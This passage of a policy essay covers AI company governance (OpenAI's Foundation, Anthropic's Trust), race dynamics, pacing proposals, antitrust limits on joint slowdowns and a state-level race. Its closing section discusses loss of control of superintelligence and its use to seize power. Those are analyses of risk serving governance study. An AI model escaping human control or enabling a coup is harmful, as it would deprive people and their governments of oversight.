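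Directors who do make that argument have a lot of freedom, because courts seldom second-guess informed directors who have no personal stake in a decision. Suppose that delaying an AI model would cost its developer $3 billion and remove a 5% risk of an accident that would cost it $100 billion. The delay would spare the company an expected loss of $5 billion, more than the delay costs, so an ordinary board could lawfully order it. The law matters more when most of the danger falls on others. If the same delay would instead prevent $10 billion of expected harm, only $1 billion of it to the company, a board that admitted to delaying for everyone else's sake would be taking a legal risk.

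Investors who might sell their shares and executives who own shares probably put more pressure on AI companies to hurry than judges do. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that the law forces these companies to hurry.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

Since 2013 Delaware has allowed companies to become public benefit corporations. Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. In the last example, the delay costs shareholders a net $2 billion and spares everyone else $9 billion. A board would favour the delay if it gave other people's losses more than about 22% as much weight as shareholders' losses. But the statute doesn't set the weights, so another board could give other people's losses only 10% as much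 weight and release the model without delay.

Few people could challenge that choice. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a publicly traded company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. A rich campaign group could afford that, but it would lose if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could approve, because the law treats such directors as having done their duty.

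Delaware's first ruling on these duties came in July 2026, in a case about the sale of a public benefit corporation. The court decided that the directors did not simply have to get the best price for shareholders, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). The form therefore protects a board that wants to be careful, but it does little to make a board careful. That requires someone other than the shareholders to choose the directors.

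### OpenAI's board and its staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, without owners. It needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take investment but capped the returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get anything above that. The non-profit's board kept full control, and most of its members had no shares in the company. OpenAI's charter also promised that it would stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI and help it instead.

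On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computers, offered to hire him and anyone who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to join Microsoft. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him soon left the board.

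The non-profit had all the legal powers it needed but could not use them without wrecking the company, because the staff could leave and take their knowledge with them. The episode is weaker evidence about whether a mission can restrain profit. A law firm's review later concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development, and employees may have supported him out of loyalty as well as for the money.

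In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control. It dropped that part of the plan the following May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there. The version they accepted in October 2025 turned the company into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's statement on the restructuring, stresses that the Foundation still controls the business.

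The Foundation's formal control is strong. It appoints and can remove all the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. On safety questions the directors must consider only the mission, a stricter rule than the balancing of interests that Delaware law requires. Fortune (2026) points out that the Foundation could sell all its shares and still choose the board. However, when the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

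The Foundation also has its own reason to want a high share price. OpenAI was worth $852 billion when it filed draft papers for a share offering in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), so the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $220 billion. A delay that lowered the company's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation about $22 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. Even directors with no interest in getting rich could find that hard to accept.

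Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, sued it and Altman for $150 billion over its move away from its charitable origins. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). WIRED's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic* reports that Musk lost because he sued too late, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI broke its promises. California's attorney general is investigating, and Fortune notes that no independent appraiser checked whether the non-profit got a fair price for what it gave up. So far the two attorneys general have changed OpenAI's plans more than its board or Musk has, probably because staff cannot defeat them by threatening to resign.

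### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The Trust's power to choose directors grew in stages, and the Trust now elects four of the seven, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The trustees serve one-year terms and appoint their own colleagues and successors. Current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

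Shareholders elect the other three directors, but the seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that this share lapses if the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders.

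| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Who elects the directors?** | The Foundation elects all of them | The Trust elects four, and the founders' share normally decides the other three |
| **Who can dismiss the chief executive?** | The company's board | The company's board |
| **Who can block a release?** | The board or the Foundation's safety committee | The board, whose majority the Trust can replace |
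| **Who can overrule the mission's guardians?** | Nobody inside the company, but the attorneys general can enforce the 2025 conditions | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

The Trust cannot stop a release directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who thought a model was too dangerous would have to persuade their four directors or replace them, and the model might be released before they could do either.

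The last row of the table matters most if the Trust ever tries to use its power. Before the offering, a large enough majority of investors could have abolished the Trust, a power that Fortune (2026) calls a "kill switch". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders will run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. The founders also have the most to lose from a fall in the share price. Each has about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

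The Trust has never publicly fought with the company's management. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop, the trustees did not publicly object, perhaps because they agreed. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If they made the board dismiss Amodei, they could face the same threat of resignations that defeated OpenAI's directors.

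### Selling shares to the public

Three AI developers took steps towards the stock market in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised a record $75 billion in June, and Anthropic passed that record in November, CBS News reported. OpenAI filed draft papers in June but had not set a date. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) quotes the company as saying that some of its plans "are likely easier as a private company". OpenAI has told WIRED that it will keep its structure after an offering.

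Just before the sale, Anthropic told investors on the first page of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against its mission and the interests of others. Lichtenberg quotes a blunter warning from the October version, that public shareholders generally cannot affect any vote "regardless of how they vote". A fund that wants faster growth therefore cannot replace Anthropic's directors, though it might be able to at an ordinary company.

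Before the sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit duty might put some investors off. There was little sign of this in the share price, which Anthropic set at $83 after planning for $70 to $78. Some buyers may like the mission, but the simplest explanation is that they do not expect it to cost them much, and they had some reason to think so. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, and will not slow down unless the whole industry does. The filing is written for people deciding whether they will make money, and he also finds in it a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up AI research.

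Suppliers may put more pressure on Anthropic than shareholders do. Zinner reports that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The offering gave Anthropic enough cash to get through a short pause, but in a long one it would have to pay for computers without the revenue to cover them, as would a charity with the same contracts.

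### Have these structures slowed anyone down?

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three leading developers, have unusual structures, and both race. This is evidence against the remedy, at least in the forms they chose. If control by a charity or a trust made developers much slower, Google, an ordinary company, should have moved well ahead of them. All three have published similar safety policies, and Google was the most hesitant of them before ChatGPT.

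But nobody knows how OpenAI and Anthropic would have behaved as ordinary companies. They might have been more reckless. Their structures may also have helped them become leading AI companies by attracting researchers who would not have joined a company that existed only to make money. Three companies with different histories, leaders and products are also too few for a fair comparison.

Following one company through a change of structure would be more informative. Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up that status the next year, but it was too young to have much of a record. Anthropic's public offering makes a better test, because the company's testing periods and delays from before November 2026 are partly on record. The baseline is low, since outside testers sometimes had only a few days with a model even before Anthropic had public shareholders. If testers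 get even less time from now on, pressure from the stock market could be the cause, but so could stronger competition.

### Sharing the prize

A cap on returns makes winning less valuable without changing who runs the company. OpenAI's cap was so high that it would have mattered only after enormous success, and OpenAI removed it when it wanted more capital. Any company that adopts a cap alone faces similar pressure to remove it, since investors can take their money to a rival that has no cap.

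Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues avoid part of this problem in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). They propose that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits that amount to a noticeable share of the world's economic output. Signing costs little while such profits are unlikely, and they argue that even an ordinary company's directors could lawfully sign to earn goodwill. In their illustration, a company gives nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output is $100 trillion and a company earns $2 trillion in a year, it gives $9 billion from the second band and $200 billion from the third. It keeps about 90% of its profit, so it still has nearly as much reason to try to win the race.

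A larger share would not necessarily help either, because the effect depends on who receives it. Suppose two companies compete for a prize of $1,000 billion. If they go at the same speed, each wins half the time, and if only one rushes, it wins 60% of the time. Each company that rushes adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The table shows what one company can expect to earn, in billions of dollars, if the winner keeps everything, gives 30% to the public or gives 30% to the loser, much as Tan proposed for countries.

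| | Both go steadily | It rushes, the rival does not | The rival rushes, it does not | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Winner keeps everything** | 500 | 540 | 360 | 400 |
| **30% to the public** | 350 | 378 | 252 | 280 |
| **30% to the loser** | 500 | 486 | 414 | 400 |

When the winner keeps everything, the companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Rushing earns more whether the rival goes steadily (540 against 500) or rushes (400 against 360), so both rush. Giving 30% of the profit to the public doesn't change this, because it reduces every payoff by the same proportion. It would help somewhat if the people in charge also feared for their lives, since that loss would not shrink with the profit. Giving 30% to the loser makes going steadily the better choice whatever the rival does, and any share above about 22% would be enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, giving the loser 30% would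 lower enmity from 1 to about 0.57. For two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, it would lower the chance of disaster from 50% to 12.5%.

The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is like the second row. It is generous and may show that they care about more than money, but it does not by itself make winning less attractive compared with the danger.

Something like the third row already exists. According to Zinner, Google owned about 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering, so Google profits if Anthropic beats it. That stake is too small to change the choice in the example, where a company with a stake in its rival, but no outside owner of its own, would need about 29%. Competition authorities object to larger stakes because companies that own much of each other have less reason to cut prices. A guaranteed payment for losing could also tempt new developers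 to enter the race just to collect it.

### Public ownership

Governments could also take a share of the wealth that AI companies are competing for. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed that large American companies give shares worth 2.5% of their value every year to a fund that would pay every adult citizen. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, like Anthropic, that would be $37.5 billion in the first year. The proposal would spread the wealth from AI widely, which may be reason enough to adopt it. But its effect on the race would resemble the second row of the table, because the companies would still earn more by winning.

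Full public ownership goes further, since it would leave no private owners to enrich. A government that took over all its country's developers could also end the race between them, but it might still race other states, as the builders of the atomic bomb did. It would also hold the kind of power that Cowen fears most.

A government that depends partly on AI profits may find it harder to restrict AI. Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a public fund and pays residents a yearly dividend, and the size of that dividend is a recurring issue in state elections. If American voters received a similar payment from AI companies, a politician who wanted to slow those companies down would have to justify a smaller payment to voters.

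## Agreements among companies to slow down

A new owner or charter changes only one company, but developers could agree to slow down together. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines what would make that easier. All three were then at OpenAI, whose 2018 charter promised to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

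### Five conditions for cooperation

In their game, a company cooperates by keeping up an acceptable level of safety work on the understanding that others will do the same. It can still compete for customers and research results. If p is the chance that its rival will cooperate, cooperating is better when p × the reward + (1 − p) × the sucker's payoff is greater than p × the temptation + (1 − p) × the punishment. With the Stag Hunt payoffs used earlier (a reward of 4, a sucker's payoff of 0, and 3 for both the temptation and the punishment), p has to be above 75%.

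Askell and colleagues' first condition is a higher p, and each of the other four changes one payoff. For each of those four, the table shows how much trust a company needs when that payoff changes by one point. The last column gives illustrative examples.

| Condition | Change | Trust needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | p rises | 75% | Inspectors confirm that a rival keeps its word |
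| **Shared upside** | Reward rises to 5 | 60% | Customers pay more for safer AI |
| **Low exposure** | Sucker's payoff rises to 1 | 67% | The winner shares its profits with the loser |
| **Low advantage** | Temptation falls to 2 | 60% | Shared research leaves a cheat with less of a lead |
| **Shared downside** | Punishment falls to 2 | 67% | Evidence shows that an all-out race is more dangerous than companies thought |

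If all four payoffs change at once, the trust needed drops to 25%, so several modest measures together could achieve what no single one can. A company that visibly keeps its word also gives its rival a reason to do the same, and a visible breach has the opposite effect. Vague agreements are a problem because companies can't respond to a breach if they disagree about whether it happened.

Other industries have tried to police themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Experts generally think the nuclear institute has worked better, perhaps because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the plants and punish their owners. The nuclear companies also founded it in 1979,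 just after the accident at Three Mile Island, when they had good reason to think that another company's accident could ruin them too.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

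Armstrong and colleagues' model shows why such a promise could be valuable. When every team's capability is public, the leader has to skimp on safety to stay ahead of the runner-up. If its only rival promised to drop out, the leader could choose total safety, but if a third team were still in the race, the leader would have to stay ahead of that team instead.

The weakness of OpenAI's promise is that the company would judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI. The charter provides for no outside check on that judgment and no penalty for breaking the promise. The promise also doesn't apply when two developers are equally close, since neither is clearly about to build AGI first.

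OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, found no mention of stepping aside in them. OpenAI now expects to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". The old charter was still on its website in June, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by it. OpenAI certainly has more to lose by helping another developer than it did as a small non-profit in 2018, because it now has investors who expect a return.

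### From an open letter to a proposed law

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) recalls that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 letter asking developers to stop training their strongest models for six months, and that no developer stopped. In June 2026, however, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause would need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

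The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Fortune calls the wording careful and slightly vague. Employees could sign it without wanting a slowdown yet, although some badly wanted one. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities.

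The government had meanwhile shown that it could restrict companies without their agreement. Fortune reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures affected who could use finished models but did not stop companies from training new ones.

In early September a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026) called on developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. Later that month Amodei published a plan with three steps:

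1. Each leading developer takes in embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under this plan, embedded evaluators would test finished models, examine how the company trains its models, check whether it keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any later agreement on speed. He thinks a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two of study could now greatly reduce the risk.

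Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call, according to Axios, but only the plan's first step came with a firm commitment, from Anthropic and then OpenAI. About a week later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared reporting of incidents. The same document lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. OpenAI wants to use that researcher to work on safety and to keep people involved as AI improves itself, but automated AI research is also the technology Amodei most wants to slow down.

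The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September recommends embedded evaluators and provides for safety audits but, as Gan points out, does not limit the speed of AI development. Because the accord is not a statute, any penalty would have to come from powers the government already has. Those powers can be considerable, as Anthropic and OpenAI had found out that summer.

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and broader pacing of the most capable models. The law would let the government block training it considered too risky. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness.

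The same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues both for building smarter AI and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want developers to agree on such limits, which would evolve over time, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold. OpenAI suggests tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a rule that requires proof before each step could be strict. But neither principle contains a number, and limits that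 evolve could be raised whenever a developer reaches them.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employees' letter (July)** | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| **Amodei's first plan (September)** | Anthropic and OpenAI, to take in evaluators | The evaluators | Damage to reputation |
| **White House Accord (September)** | Nobody, as far as speed is concerned | Safety auditors | Probably the government's goodwill |
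| **Amodei's proposed law (November)** | Every leading developer, if Congress passes it | Evaluators, auditors and the government | Whatever Congress decides |
| **OpenAI's proposal (November)** | Nobody yet | Not settled | None yet |

Selling shares to the public may have made Anthropic's promises slightly more binding, because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. But they would have to show that the deception cost them money, and breaking a promise to go slowly might make them richer.

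### A wait before AI helps to build better AI

The most specific proposal is Amodei's, for a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a new leading model before using it to help build the next one. Developers increasingly use models this way, and better models do the work faster. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

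Anthropic has adopted a shorter version "as an experiment". Amodei promises that for 14 days after training such a model, the company will not apply it "to research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The period could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

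The wait delays progress by much less than its length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the last. During a 60-day wait, a developer using the old model does work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so it loses 10 days. Twelve such waits would delay progress by four months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a detailed forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the group whose scenario Gan used. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, although his proposal also includes other forms of pacing. Häggström calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Even on his optimistic assumption that AI will take six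 more generations of Claude to reach dangerous levels, the waits would total only 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who should stop the car but offers only to slow down from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

These calculations measure only the delay. A wait also gives people time to examine a model before it starts to shape its successors, and a flaw found then is presumably easier to contain. Fourteen days is short for this purpose too. It includes ten working days, more than outside testers got with several recent models but half of what is appropriate under the European code of practice. A 60-day wait would include about 42 working days.

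The rule will also be hard to check. Evaluators could look at records of which model Anthropic's researchers used and when, but they would have to decide which work was "aimed at" improving capabilities. The same software might be used for both a safety experiment and a training run. As Anthropic has worded the rule, the period it covers starts after training, which leaves open whether researchers may use a model that is nearly finished. Askell and colleagues warned about gaps like these. If a rival adopts the rule too, each company will have to trust the other's interpretation of it.

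Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading afterward. The rise had other possible causes that week, and shareholders may have noticed how little the measures would cost. Still, it makes it harder for a developer to cite investors' reaction as a reason not to be a little more cautious.

### When an agreement is illegal

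Anthropic can slow down on its own, but agreeing with OpenAI and Google to slow down could break American antitrust law, which protects competition. A joint slowdown is the hardest kind of cooperation to reconcile with that law. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law may discourage even useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests.

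A court would first ask whether the companies had an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", so it does not apply to a company that pauses alone. Similar behavior by two companies is not enough to prove an agreement either. The developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model, who slow down because each can see the other doing so, could in principle stay within the law if they never discussed it. But a court can infer an unwritten agreement from what companies say and do.

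Customers brought an antitrust suit in the autumn of 2026, after AI leaders began to endorse pacing publicly. Such claims depend heavily on proving an agreement. Altman's reply to Amodei, "we will do the same", sounds like one, but it was about evaluators, who don't reduce what either company sells. The antitrust risk would have been much greater if he had said the same words about delaying a model.

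If the court found that there was an agreement, it would then choose how to judge it. Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. Felstead points out that a joint pause looks like a limit on output, because companies that would otherwise have developed and sold new products agree not to.

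The risk depends on the design. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. There are several ways to set this up:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This is fairly safe legally, but nothing holds the others to it.
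- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible than a direct agreement, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
- The developers sign an agreement with one another. This gives the most assurance and carries the most legal risk.

Firm commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties make a pause trustworthy. They also make it easier to attack in court, because they help prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

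In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a defence similar to the one companies would probably make, that their agreement protected the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public and judges could not make an exception for one profession.

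Felstead thinks AI might get more sympathy, since its gravest risks fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developers. This hazard externality distinguishes the cases to some extent. A customer who wanted a safer bridge could pay a better engineer, but nobody can buy protection from a catastrophe caused by somebody else's AI. But an unsafe bridge also kills people who did not choose the engineer, and the Court was not persuaded.

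Even a company that expected to win an antitrust case might not want to risk one, because successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If a six-month pause by Anthropic and OpenAI made their customers pay $5 billion more, the two companies could owe $15 billion. Felstead adds that state attorneys general can sue even when the federal government chooses not to.

### Permission from the government

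The federal government could reduce this risk in several ways, the mildest of which is advice. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead would like the new version to explain when a court might judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Neither kind of advice would stop customers or states from suing.

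Two existing statutes give companies some protection from antitrust claims. A 1984 law makes courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that report their project to the government are liable only for the losses they cause, rather than triple damages. This law would suit shared safety research better than a pause. The Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision when national defence requires it, and gives them a legal defence against antitrust claims. Medical suppliers made such agreements in 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic. A president who considered uncontrolled AI a threat to national defence could perhaps use the same power to let AI companies agree to slow down, though nobody has tested this.

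Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law or, more simply, order every developer to slow down. Felstead thought the cleanest solution was a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger levels, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Such a law would also apply to every developer and penalize optimists who would otherwise carry on. He did not expect Congress to pass one soon.

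Amodei conceded in September that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging", and by October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

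### The charge of capture

Others shared the administration's suspicion. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes a demand that companies "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." From the other side of politics, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. It proposes a different structure for safety talks between companies, for use until there is "real leadership" in Washington.

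Critics have good reason to be suspicious, because companies that agree to delay new products can also keep prices high, and a broad exemption might protect them while they did it. In Gan's model, the slow speed that reduces the danger most also makes a cartel of developers richest, which is another reason to worry. But talks alone may not be enough. Developers can lawfully discuss test methods without an exemption, but according to Felstead, the legal risk begins when they commit to stopping. Without commitments, each developer would wonder whether the others had really paused. Felstead opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one, with conditions that prevent companies from using it as a cover for ordinary collusion.

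Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned whether companies that want antitrust exemptions can also sincerely want more regulation. A company can consistently ask for both if the exemption is meant to last only until Congress acts. A company that only wanted a cartel would have little reason to ask for inspectors and binding rules too. Ferguson's doubt is more persuasive when applied to companies that ask for rules in public and lobby against them in private.

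A related charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry uses the rules meant to restrain it for its own benefit. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term to describe Amodei's November plan. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* had already urged readers to be wary when someone with so much money at stake in AI asks for aggressive regulation.

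Parts of the plan could favour large companies. If audits and risk assessments cost $50 million a year, that is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $500 million a year. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would exempt most start-ups, though perhaps not the few that are about to catch up.

Other parts of the plan would hurt the leading companies most. A compulsory wait does more harm to a developer whose newest model is far better than anything else it could use, and it gives weaker rivals time to catch up. Amodei also wants to keep companies liable for their carelessness and let states pass stricter laws, whereas an industry that had captured its regulator would probably ask for protection from both. The whole plan therefore looks like a poor way to protect the leaders from competition, but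 Congress could easily keep the audits and drop the wait. Whether Anthropic supported or opposed that version of the law would be better evidence of its motives than the essay is.

Anthropic is keeping its 14-day wait even though no other company has promised to do the same. In Gan's model of three developers, one that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, and Anthropic's slowdown is far smaller than the one Gan modelled. A federal law could also bind OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, but not developers in China, which is why the third step of Amodei's September plan needs governments.

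## Agreements among states

No court can punish the United States or China for breaking an agreement, as a court could punish a company. An agreement between them therefore lasts only while each prefers keeping it to breaking it, and each needs a way to find out in time to respond if the other has broken it.

States also have more at stake than companies. A company that loses the race loses money, but the law still protects its staff and property, whereas a state that falls far enough behind may have nobody to protect it. Unlike a company, a state can also attack a rival that is pulling ahead. Coordination is easier for states in one respect, because a government can order its developers to slow down without worrying about antitrust law.

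### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, address people who want the United States to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task, before China does. They take two premises from those people:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, which even a rival's nuclear weapons cannot offset.
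2. Governments know this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.

They then argue that anyone who accepts both premises should not want to race, because racing creates three dangers.

The first danger is war between great powers. If an American superintelligence could disarm China, Chinese leaders would have a reason to attack American data centres before the system was ready. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not realise what was at stake, but then America would have no Chinese rival to beat. America might keep its project secret, but data centres on that scale are very hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would have to be so close that America had no time to spare for safety. If China can steal the research, America gains no lead, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

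The second danger is loss of control. Only a very sudden jump in capability would give one state a decisive advantage, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. But methods of controlling AI are most likely to fail after such a jump, and losing control would be most dangerous with an AI that could defeat every army.

The third is concentration of power. Even if superintelligence obeyed orders, the few people giving them would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. They might use it to stage a coup and end democracy in a country that had entered the race to protect it.

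Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states should prefer mutual restraint but lack a way to verify it. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if the other is more than one-ninth likely to do the same, so even quite poor verification would be enough.

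That result depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 9, the required chance would be one half, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who expects a careful American project to succeed would choose a value well above 2. Another of their examples shows how easily restraint can fail. A government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence will still build one if it thinks there is a 20% chance that China otherwise would, and regards a Chinese victory as no better than extinction.

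Rendall and colleagues identify three risks: losing the race, starting a war and losing control. They are less sure that a rival would strike first. Political leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues describe other ways a war could start. Governments might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons to save time. Analysts can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, so both sides in a crisis might expect to win. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

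Leaders who don't believe in superintelligence are less likely to launch a first strike, but they are also less careful about losing control of AI. They also have little reason to sign a treaty against superintelligence, which is a problem for Katzke and Futerman.

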